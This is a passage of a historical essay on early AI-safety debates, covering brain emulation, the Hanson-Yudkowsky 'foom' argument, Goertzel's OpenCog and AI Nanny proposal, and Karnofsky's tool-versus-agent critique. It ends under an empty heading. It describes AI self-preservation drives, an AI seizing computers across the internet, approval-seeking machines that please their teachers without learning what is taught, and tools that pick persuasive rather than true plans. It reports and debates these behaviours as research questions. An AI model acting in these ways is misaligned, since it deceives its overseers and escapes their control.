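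*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers three versions of this hope: copying trusted individuals to work on safety during a dangerous period, enhancing an emulation step by step until it becomes a superintelligence, and studying an emulation as a working example of human values. The memo rejects all three, partly because of cost and partly because AI developers can inspect and test their systems more thoroughly than anyone could test a copied human. That last point is weaker than it looks, because developers can read a system's internal states without understanding them, and people have long experience of judging one another.

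Bostrom feared that scientists who had worked out some of the brain's methods might use them to build AI before they could copy a whole person. Such a machine could have human-like abilities without human values, and he feared that it might be less safe than AI designed from scratch. The roadmap had listed useful results for AI among the benefits of partial success. The memo estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes so little to AI. This rough calculation suggests that the danger has shrunk.

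Copies can also be altered. Hanson pointed out that somebody with a stored mind could try drugs or torture on it, observe the result, and start again from the same point as often as they liked. He did not advocate such experiments, but he expected someone to perform them if they worked. A thief who took one copy could make millions of slaves. Copies could also be altered by accident. According to the memo, if researchers made small errors in the rules by which synapses change, the effect might resemble long-term drug use, and the copy could turn out "effectively drunk or insane".

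By Hanson's own economic reasoning, even a perfect copy might not keep its values. Lenders would look for people who would work for very little and whose values were easy to change. Families of copies that spent money on anything unproductive would grow more slowly than the rest. Hanson expected this selection to remove "frills" and the wish for children, and to make the death of a copy seem no worse than forgetting a party. He accepted these changes as part of a richer world. Bostrom described a similar process in 2002, but thought it could end in an existential disaster.

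Emulations would not remove the risk from AI, since somebody would probably still build it later. Suppose AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if it comes first, and the arrival of emulations carries a 10 per cent risk of its own. Making emulations first then helps only if they reduce the later risk from AI to below about 11 per cent. At 11 per cent, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.9 × 0.89, or about 80 per cent, the same as if AI came first. Emulations might lower the risk from AI by giving careful people more time to think, but fast emulated programmers could also build AI sooner.

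### Whether one project could outgrow the world

Hanson expected uploads to spread through markets, with many owners and lenders, while Yudkowsky expected one AI to outpace everyone else. They argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which uses "foom" for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

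Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of makers and users.

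Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools were the wrong comparison. He thought an AI that could redesign itself would be as big an innovation as the human brain, which had let humans take over the world from other animals. The important factor, he argued, was how quickly a project could use its output in its next round of work. Engelbart's mouse did not make Engelbart more intelligent, but a better AI would be better at designing AI. He added that a single AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then keep rivals off them.

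Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the world's output, and the rest of the world doubles its output every twenty years. The project overtakes everyone else in about 20 months if it doubles every month, or in 21 years if it doubles every year. If rivals can copy each advance after a year, the project that doubles monthly still has about 4,000 times the output its rivals can reach, while the one that doubles yearly has only twice as much. Yudkowsky expected the self-improvement loop to be fast. Hanson expected information to leak, as it had with farming and industry, which spread to many groups instead of leaving a single winner.

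If one project can get far ahead of the others, the Singularity Institute was right to concentrate on the goals of the first AI. If none can, laws, property and trade will still matter after machines surpass humans, and Hanson's advice about savings makes sense. Hanson also listed conditions that make such a lead less likely, including shared technical standards, competitors that own parts of one another, and information leaks. Yudkowsky accepted the list but objected to Hanson's use of "friendliness" for it. He wrote that a mind could be far more powerful than all others and still harm nobody, so an AI's goals were a separate question from its lead.

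Neither side had measured the speed of the loop. Engelbart's failure is one case of people using tools, and the rise of humans is one case of evolution producing brains, so both are weak evidence about software that rewrites itself. The argument also applies to emulations, since a project that could copy its best researchers a thousand times would have a faster loop than Engelbart did.

### What researchers can copy now

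Researchers have finished step 3 for a fly but have barely begun it for a mammal. The table draws on the review by Zanichelli and colleagues, which describes the field as of September 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, for about ten worms | About 50% | Crawling and other basic behaviour |
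| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for an adult female brain and a male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | About 80% | Eye control, following a moving scene |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
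| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Activity of a greatly simplified network |

The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, they have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells.

Wiring alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the worm faithfully. The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, moves a simulated body convincingly, but its synapses never change, so it can't learn, and it doesn't copy any particular worm. Step 4 is the obstacle because researchers rarely have both a wiring map and recordings from the same animal, and electron microscopes show few of the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts. The fly models have the same weakness,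 although they do impressively well at predicting the activity of real neurons largely from a map.

The number of simulated neurons is a poor measure of progress on its own. In 2024 a team simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human has, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation took two minutes to cover one second of activity, and it did not reproduce the wiring of any person's brain.

The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, but mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging a mouse brain and $7–21 billion for human checking. Better software has since sharply reduced the need for checking. *State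 of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) includes a projection of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would lower the cost of a human wiring map to $86 billion.

The same summary suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. If that works, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so more money could speed up the work, but preparing and scanning tissue would still take time.

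### Emulation and AI compared

The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treats emulation as an independent route to general AI that might advance even if deep learning stalled. Deep learning has not stalled, and a current AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person would need several hours at $40,000 an hour. Hanson's researchers had estimated that human-level AI was centuries away, but the 2026 memo forecasts it within twenty years and probably within five to ten, well before Schons's date for a human emulation.

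Hanson was right that people might obtain intelligent software without understanding how minds work, but he expected them to get it from brain tissue. Companies instead got much of it by training models on human writing. Schons told the Allen Institute that "in a sense, large language models are brain simulators", since they reproduce behaviour without the structure behind it. The models acquired a good deal of human knowledge from this training, but not necessarily human motives.

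Advanced AI could make emulation easier by tracing neurons and designing experiments. Even with that help, the memo estimates that it would take 3 to 12 months to learn the rules that neurons follow, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and another 2 to 4 months to scan a human. AI would keep improving during that time unless its developers stopped. The plan to copy humans first therefore now depends on a worldwide halt to AI development. The memo's estimate of the chance that such a halt happens and emulations are useful is about 1 per cent.

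## Ben Goertzel and the open development of general AI

Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and AI researcher, has spent nearly thirty years trying to design a mind, something Hanson thought people would manage only long after they had copied one. For a time Goertzel held a senior title at the Singularity Institute, and he agreed with it that machines would probably surpass humans this century and might wipe them out. But he thought the way to make such machines safe was to build simple ones soon, in public, and learn from them.

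### From Webmind to SingularityNET

Goertzel's first AI company, Webmind, started in New York in 1997 with venture capital. Its programmers hoped that a general intelligence would emerge from many interacting pieces of software, and meanwhile developed tools for sorting text and predicting financial markets. The company collapsed in 2001, after the dot-com crash cut off its funding. One of its employees, Shane Legg, later co-founded DeepMind. He also suggested that Goertzel use the name "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a machine that can learn and reason in many fields instead of performing one task.

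Some of the staff followed Goertzel to a new company, Novamente, which supported itself with contracts from businesses and government agencies. It built virtual-world animals that could learn tricks from players, along with a more general AI system.

That system supplied the first code for OpenCog, an open-source project that Novamente and the Singularity Institute jointly paid to start in 2008. The institute had dropped its own open-source plan eight years earlier. In a 2010 blog post that IEET also published, Goertzel wrote that he had taken the title of Director of Research at the institute, but that OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The institute lost interest in the project when Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as its head. Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

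OpenCog keeps its knowledge in a network of weighted links. Several methods work on this network at once: one reasons with probabilities, another writes small programs, and a third decides what deserves attention. In 2012 Goertzel estimated that programmers had implemented about half the design. He expected the finished system to be "a sort of idiot savant childlike mind" that people would have to educate. OpenCog never reached that stage. Goertzel was still taking on ordinary AI contracts to pay his mortgage.

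Goertzel also founded a conference series on AGI, which began in Memphis in 2008. The first proceedings included Steve Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives", which argued that almost any advanced AI would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and preserve its goals. The institute came to rely on that argument, but Goertzel rejected it. At the 2009 conference, he, his father Ted and Seth Baum surveyed experts and found that a substantial share expected human-level AI within a few decades. People who attend such a conference probably expect human-level AI sooner than other researchers do.

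In 2017 Goertzel and his partners founded SingularityNET and raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. They built an online market where anyone can offer AI services and programs can buy services from one another, much as Miller and Drexler had imagined in "agoric computing". SingularityNET also supports Hyperon, a complete rewrite of OpenCog with its own programming language, which lets programs inspect and change programs. The Singularity Institute had wanted Flare to do something similar. In 2024 SingularityNET combined its token with those of Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, but Ocean withdrew in October 2025. The market works, but neither it nor Hyperon has produced a general AI.

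### The "Scary Idea"

When Goertzel blogged about OpenCog in 2010, some readers influenced by the institute told him they hoped it would fail, because they believed it would otherwise kill everyone. He answered in October with the post that IEET carried. He used "Scary Idea" to mean the belief that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He accepted that AGI could end humanity and disputed only how likely this was. He said he had found no clear argument for the idea in the institute's writings, so he put one together from four premises.

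| Premise | Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence might bring empathy with it |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would soon stop respecting them | Doubtful, because human values have kept changing and are fairly robust |
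| A hard takeoff (extremely fast self-improvement) is fairly likely at some level of intelligence, and people could hardly stop it | Possible, but very unlikely until a machine has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, which will happen gradually |
| A hard takeoff would probably end badly unless the machine was provably Friendly from the start | Unknown, and people will learn more from experiments with early systems |

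He granted that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. But his reply to the second premise misses part of it. People with bodies and families made every past change in human values. The institute feared a machine that started with a slightly wrong copy of those values and lacked the needs that keep people's values within limits.

Goertzel mostly said that he did not know whether a hard takeoff would happen or how it would turn out. Someone equally uncertain might assign a 50 per cent chance to a hard takeoff and a 50 per cent chance that it would go badly if it happened, which makes a 25 per cent chance of disaster. That is well short of "highly likely", so Goertzel is right about the wording. But 25 per cent is also the lowest figure Bostrom considered reasonable for all existential risks combined.

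Goertzel had a better case against demanding proof. A proof about a mathematical machine might not hold for a real one, because scientists may revise their account of the physical laws that govern it. Nobody knew how to turn the everyday idea of safety into a goal precise enough to use in a proof. He also suspected that any powerful mind running on affordable hardware would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its goals while rewriting itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build, and the institute never produced a proof either.

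Two years later, the institute's director, Muehlhauser, answered Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), an exchange of arguments that ran from January to March. Goertzel recalled that Anna Salamon of the institute had told his class at Rutgers University in 2010 that an AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. Asked why, she said that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. Goertzel objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. By his account, she then fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

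Goertzel wanted the institute to withdraw the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that many people at the institute believed the idea and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them. One reader replied that the argument was simple and didn't depend on claims about random minds. According to this reader, a hard takeoff would make the machine enormously powerful and fix its goals, and if those goals left out anything people value, the results would be horrible. This is a better argument than Salamon's, but it still assumes a hard takeoff, and it doesn't explain why leaving out one minor value would be as bad as leaving out most of them.

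The two men also disagreed about whether a machine's goals can be stupid. Goertzel said that a plan to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and he suspected that no highly intelligent system would stick to it. Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only by human standards, and that a machine with that goal would be unlikely to give it up. Goertzel answered that choosing every action based on explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so less deliberate processes would influence any real system and might draw it away from such a goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument. Even if he was right, whatever the machine did instead would not necessarily be good for people.

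Goertzel had not changed his mind by 2015, when he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had shown a catastrophe to be possible but often talked as if they had shown it to be likely (Goertzel, 2015). He also thought they had mistaken the dangers of one kind of AI, the kind that maximises a reward, for dangers of AI in general.

### Building early and teaching by example

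Goertzel proposed instead to treat machine ethics as an experimental science. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, game characters, robot servants, and assistants for scientists, and study both their behavior and their thinking. They would use the results to develop a theory of intelligence and ethics. Humanity would then decide together whether to create something superhuman, pause, or build a machine to watch over everyone.

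In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) explained how the teaching might work in OpenCog:

1. A human player acts as teacher to a character that OpenCog controls in a game world. The character starts out wanting the teacher's approval.
2. It learns from praise and reproach, and from watching how the teacher treats others. The teacher also explains the reasons for each judgement.
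3. The lessons suit its stage of development. It learns to share with others before it hears about justice in the abstract.
4. Many people teach in parallel, in different settings, and the system looks for what their lessons have in common.

They wanted the machine to have stable top-level goals and derive its other goals from them, which humans do only loosely. They chose to depart from the human model because people with great power and no oversight often abuse it.

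A machine that starts out wanting approval may learn to please its teachers instead of learning what they are trying to teach, as Yudkowsky had warned about AIs trained with smiles or a reward button. Explanations help only if the machine already cares what the teacher means. Goertzel and Pitt hadn't tested this. Their characters at the time had drives for energy, certainty and company, and the two men acknowledged that they had not chosen these drives to make the characters friendly.

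Goertzel and Pitt also wanted to spread control over both the values the machine would learn and the machines themselves. People with opposing views would settle on the values by exploring imagined futures together in great detail, as South Africans had done while negotiating the end of apartheid, until everyone found enough of their own view in the result. Goertzel and Pitt preferred this to Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which a machine would predict what people would agree on. To spread control over the machines, they proposed a community of AIs with similar ethics that could detect and correct any member that went wrong. They admitted that this would fail if the faulty AI went through a hard takeoff and outpaced the others.

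The plan needed time, and Goertzel's own forecasts left little. In 2015 he expected human-level AI in one to two decades. Kurzweil had put sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, but Goertzel thought the gap would be much shorter. In that gap, researchers would have to develop their theory, and humanity would have to agree on what to do with it. This was why he and Pitt wanted to start early. They argued that ethical research could keep up with the machines while computers were slow, but that faster hardware would later let careless builders rush ahead.

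### Whether openness makes AI safer

Goertzel and Pitt gave two main reasons for developing AGI in the open. The first was that more people can find mistakes in public code, and outside theorists can criticise the design. The second was their distrust of any elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone. Outsiders can take over a secret project, its leaders can fight among themselves, or a member can defect, so secrecy doesn't reliably keep a dangerous machine out of the wrong hands. By 2012 the Singularity Institute preferred closed development.

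They recognised that terrorists might copy an open project and turn it into a weapon. They were somewhat reassured that terrorists make little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks and on the internet, apparently because few are skilled engineers. But they couldn't say how far this protection extends. A year earlier, Goertzel himself had weakened the case for it by arguing that technology was letting people do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and money.

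Careless builders are a harder problem than terrorists, because they may be excellent engineers. Suppose that two secretive teams each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Suppose instead that publishing the code lets critics reduce the risk to 2 per cent per team, but also lets fifty teams build the machine. The chance then rises to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. With these invented figures, openness is safer only if no more than ten teams build the machine.

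That calculation assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the other teams' machines can contain the faulty one, having more teams helps, because there are more defenders. Whether openness is safer therefore depends largely on whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

The comparison with ordinary open-source software has other limits. A fix protects only those who install it, and developers cannot recall copies others have already made. Critics can read OpenCog's logical rules, but they learn much less from the billions of numbers inside a trained neural network. Goertzel and Pitt themselves imagined one team using a copy of OpenCog to build a protective AI while another used a copy to reach the singularity first.

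### The AI Nanny

The protective machine was what Goertzel called an AI Nanny. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) wrote that he had come round to the idea "gradually and reluctantly". He thought nobody could stop technology from advancing or police its dangers well enough, and that building a Nanny would be much easier than building a superintelligence that was reliably good. It would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots, and its programmers would give it seven goals:

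- Do not change these goals.
- Do not increase your own intelligence quickly.
- Hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.
- Prevent technologies that would interfere with your other goals.
- Avoid anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.
- Listen to thoughtful humans who suggest that you are misinterpreting your goals.

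Like a human nanny, the AI Nanny would leave once humanity had matured enough to do without it. People would use the 200 years to work out what kind of singularity they wanted. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a journal article on the proposal, also considered a version that would prevent the singularity permanently.

The main objection was that building a safe Nanny already requires reliable goals. Muehlhauser and Salamon suggested in a paper that the Nanny's makers would probably have to solve the problem of keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically redesigned itself. Goertzel replied that the Nanny wouldn't redesign itself, so the problem would not arise. Muehlhauser thought it would redesign itself, because improving itself would help an advanced AI achieve its goals. Goertzel's design does explicitly forbid this, and an AI that kept to the rule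 would avoid the hardest part of the institute's problem.

The Nanny's programmers would still have to get its goals right the first time, and several of those goals are difficult. The Nanny must predict what most people would oppose if they were told about it, which is a smaller version of Yudkowsky's extrapolation. It might also count a program for repairing its mistakes as a technology that interferes with its goals. The last goal should prevent that, but Goertzel conceded that the Nanny could misinterpret that goal too. He also suggested restarting it if nobody had found a safe superintelligence after 200 years, although its instructions would by then require it to hand over the world.

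Goertzel acknowledged the drawbacks of the AI Nanny and called the idea odious, like government. Installing it would require either close cooperation between the great powers or one group acting without permission. When he imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw just after the launch, his only answer was "Oops". He hoped that an open, international and democratic project would keep its builders from adding a secret password. But the finished Nanny would concentrate more power in one place than any government has, which is hard to reconcile with his wish to spread control.

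His confidence in the Nanny is also hard to reconcile with his reply about Mickey Mouse. He saw no reason why a machine built to pursue certain goals would abandon them, and he warned against assuming that power would corrupt such a machine as it does people. If that is true of a Nanny, it should also be true of a machine with a stupid goal.

### Cosmists, Terrans and de Garis's war

Goertzel's preference for going ahead was based on a philosophy he set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). He called it cosmism, after the Russian thinkers who had hoped to conquer death and settle space. He saw humans as an early stage in the growth of intelligence through the universe. He wanted to become a "transhuman superbeing" and wanted everyone else to have the chance, but he also wanted people to be able to stay human if they preferred.

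His friend Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, used the word for a more drastic view. In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis divided humanity into Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines, or "artilects", and Terrans, who put human survival first. His Cosmists would accept the disappearance of humanity if its successors were more intelligent and perhaps kinder. He later added Cyborgists, who hope to merge with the machines, but he thought they were deluding themselves. He reckoned that even a grain of sand could in principle compute far more than the whole human race, and that the human part of any hybrid would therefore soon stop mattering.

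De Garis predicted that the dispute would end in a war later this century, fought with weapons that could kill billions. He expected the Terrans to attack first, because an artilect would be too powerful to fight once it existed. He thought the Cosmists would see the attack coming and arm themselves.

Goertzel hoped that a Friendly superintelligence would satisfy everyone except the most extreme Cosmists and Terrans, and a Nanny AI would postpone the choice between the two camps. A determined Terran could still object that the Nanny would be designed to hand control of the world to a more advanced machine eventually. Goertzel and de Garis both expected people to see superhuman AI approaching. Goertzel thought they would use the warning to learn and to agree on a plan, whereas de Garis thought they would use it to choose sides.

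## Singularity Summits and LessWrong: recruiting and training people

While Goertzel was working on OpenCog, the Singularity Institute spent most of its time looking for people. Its leaders thought that very few people could reason well enough about AI to design a Friendly one, and the institute could not have paid a research team anyway. Timelines records that in April 2003 Yudkowsky was already planning a book on rationality to attract talent. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, later estimated that a team would need at least a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians who also cared about the fate of humanity. The institute first had to build a movement large enough to include such people and fund their work. From 2006 it held a public conference to attract attention and donors, and its supporters' websites taught the people who became interested.

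### The Summits

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Peter Thiel, who had joined the institute's board of advisers three months earlier, helped to pay for it. Six more followed, one a year, in the San Francisco Bay Area and New York. The speakers came from well outside the old mailing lists. In 2008 Vinge, Kurzweil and Goertzel appeared alongside Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, and the science journalist John Horgan, a sceptic. Muehlhauser credited the Summits with bringing in the philosopher David Chalmers, who later wrote about the singularity in academic journals.

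At a panel at the 2009 Summit, Thiel said that once he had found out about the singularity, it was natural to get on board with it and "save the world", according to a reporter for The New Atlantis. But it was not clear that he shared the institute's worries. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, watched Thiel and Kurzweil speak at Summits and came away thinking that both disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to rely on transparency and strong institutions. The Summits gathered people who expected AI to be important, even if they had different ideas about what to do.

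The institute's 2009 budget was $541,080, about ten times its rate of donations in the spring of 2004. In the winter of 2010, Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who created Skype, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations.

### Teaching people to reason

Robin Hanson opened the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky became its most productive contributor. In February 2009 Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, a community site where readers could post essays and vote on one another's. By April he had finished the Sequences, a long series of essays on how people reason badly and how they could reason better.

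The essays relied heavily on Bayes's theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Yudkowsky had explained it in 2003 with the example of a screening test for breast cancer. Out of 10,000 women screened, 100 have cancer, and the test detects 80 of them. It also gives a false alarm to about 950 of the 9,900 healthy women. So of the roughly 1,030 women who test positive, just under 8 per cent have cancer, and most doctors guess far higher. Students can check their answer to a puzzle like this, but nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence in the same way, so people who become good at such puzzles may still be no better at the subject the institute cared about.

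Fiction reached people the essays did not. From 2010 to 2015, Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel whose hero thinks like a scientist. According to Timelines, at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 first discovered the institute through the novel.

LessWrong's readers did not all share Yudkowsky's priorities. About 1,090 people answered the site's 2011 survey, and roughly one in six chose unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100. Slightly more chose an engineered pandemic. Roughly one in twenty-five had signed up for cryonics, a far higher share than in the general public, though small for a community with Extropian roots. Because the respondents were keen enough to complete a long questionnaire, the figures are weak evidence about casual visitors or the few people who went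 on to work for the institute.

The institute looked for those few through its Visiting Fellows Program, which from 2009 hosted people for several weeks to work on papers. Many of them had discovered the institute through LessWrong. In 2012 the institute moved its training work into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Muehlhauser helped to launch the centre partly because the institute's own staff needed to become more rational.

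### DeepMind's founders at the 2010 Summit

The August 2010 Summit in San Francisco helped fund both AI safety and AI. GiveWell (2010) announced that Karnofsky would attend, although he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He later directed millions of dollars to the institute. Two founders of the AI company DeepMind also came. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists a talk by Demis Hassabis on combining neuroscience with machine learning as "a new approach to AGI", and one by Shane Legg, Goertzel's former employee, on measuring intelligence.

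The accounts of what happened next are much more recent. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which repeats a New York Times report, says that Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's home with a prepared remark about chess. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet him, Legg and their co-founder Mustafa Suleyman the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million.

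*Book Review*, a newsletter's summary of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, describes the institute's role. It reports that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and that Yudkowsky introduced both men to Thiel. The two accounts are compatible. The talks are on video and the investment is well established, but the chain of introductions depends on what people remembered years later. Hassabis also said he had spent a year preparing for the meeting, so he was already trying to reach Thiel. The Summit probably made that easier, but it did not give him the idea for the company.

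*Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of the same book, says that Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few others believed in it. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million.

Later retellings sometimes exaggerate the role of the institute's supporters. In a thread headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn pointed out that he had not invested in the first round. His fund invested in the next two and ended up owning about 1 per cent of the company. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate general AI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had seen some of this first-hand, but he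 was also teasing Yudkowsky, who was by then one of OpenAI's fiercest critics.

Even the modest version is awkward for the institute. It believed that AI would be catastrophic if it arrived before a theory of Friendliness, yet its conference helped a company that was trying to build AI without one. Hassabis still uses the institute's old word, and closed a Google event in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", according to Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*.

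### Karnofsky's three objections

Karnofsky spent more time on the institute than anyone else at GiveWell. In 2011, after a phone call with Tallinn and Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, he exchanged long letters with Tallinn about the institute. In May 2012 he concluded in a LessWrong post that withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than donating.

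Karnofsky supposed, for the sake of argument, that the institute had designed a superintelligence, written an apparently airtight argument that it was Friendly, and had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check it. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent. He noted that cryptographers, after decades of proving codes secure, still discover that a proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. He also argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

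Karnofsky also argued that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a "tool" to distinguish it from an "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, whereas the tool shows it to the user, with its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to follow it. A tool has no goal that it could advance by tricking anyone. A very intelligent tool could even help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's existing theory unnecessary.

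Finally, he thought the institute's scenario was too specific, because ordinary AI tools might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any earlier theory would be useless. He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet. He also saw a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, or nearly so.

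Multiplying Karnofsky's two figures gives less than a 1 per cent chance that the theory would be both relevant and successful. But the theory's value depends on how much it improves the odds compared with having no theory. If it raised the chance of a superintelligence turning out well from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, it would be worth a great deal. Muehlhauser replied that the institute had only ever claimed to reduce the risk. Karnofsky's case therefore depended mainly on whether tools offered a better way to do that.

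### Whether a tool would be safer

Yudkowsky argued that the display step hides most of the difficulty. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If its users can't check its explanation, they have to take the plan on trust. Programmers could require the tool to choose plans people find convincing, but it would then search for whatever convinces them, true or not. He concluded that anyone building a powerful tool would need the same specialists as anyone building an agent.

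He also disputed the claim that nearly all software works like Google Maps. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described how tools turn into agents in practice. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act on the answers "on as little human input as possible".

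Muehlhauser added that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection. He thought a team reckless enough to release an agent to win a race would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy would be security measures to stop it. Neither Muehlhauser nor Yudkowsky had a good answer to this argument.

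The administrator's prediction has held up best. Semafor lists AI agents among the products Google announced in May 2026, and companies build agents partly because approving every step takes up the user's time. This counts against Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI, though it doesn't refute his claim that tools are safer.

### The institute as an organisation

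Karnofsky was just as critical of how the institute worked. In interviews, its staff told Karnofsky (2011) about projects including a panel of experts to sort out the academic literature on popular topics such as nutrition. In the 2012 assessment, he gave six reasons for his poor impression of the institute, and Muehlhauser answered each one.

| Complaint | Karnofsky's evidence | Muehlhauser's answer |
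|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments | No clear published reply to any of his three objections | They are often vague, because writing them up clearly takes a lot of resources |
| Poor financial controls | A theft of $118,803 in 2009, equal to 22 per cent of the year's budget | Three or four people now check the accounts regularly |
| Few impressive endorsements | Thiel and Kurzweil had not publicly backed its specific views | The institute had hardly tried to get any |
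| No measurable tests of progress | Vague goals such as publishing more papers | Tests are desirable, but commercial products would distract from the mission |
| Too much faith in its own rationality | No achievements to match | He and his colleagues had often overestimated it |
| Little work on Friendliness | Senior staff wrote blog posts and taught rationality | Money and recruits had to come first |

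An intern, Amy Willey, had uncovered the theft. Muehlhauser had also started as an intern, in April 2011, and was running the institute by November. When he phoned its advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he listed dozens of improvements, down to making proper use of Google's free advertising for charities, and wrote that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". Yudkowsky admitted in the same comments that he had been unable to run the organisation and had known it.

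The institute changed direction over the following months. It held its first research workshop in November 2012. In December it sold the Summit, along with its name and web address, to Singularity University, and on 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Karnofsky's assessment does not fully explain these changes, since Muehlhauser had begun his reforms before it appeared.

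### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

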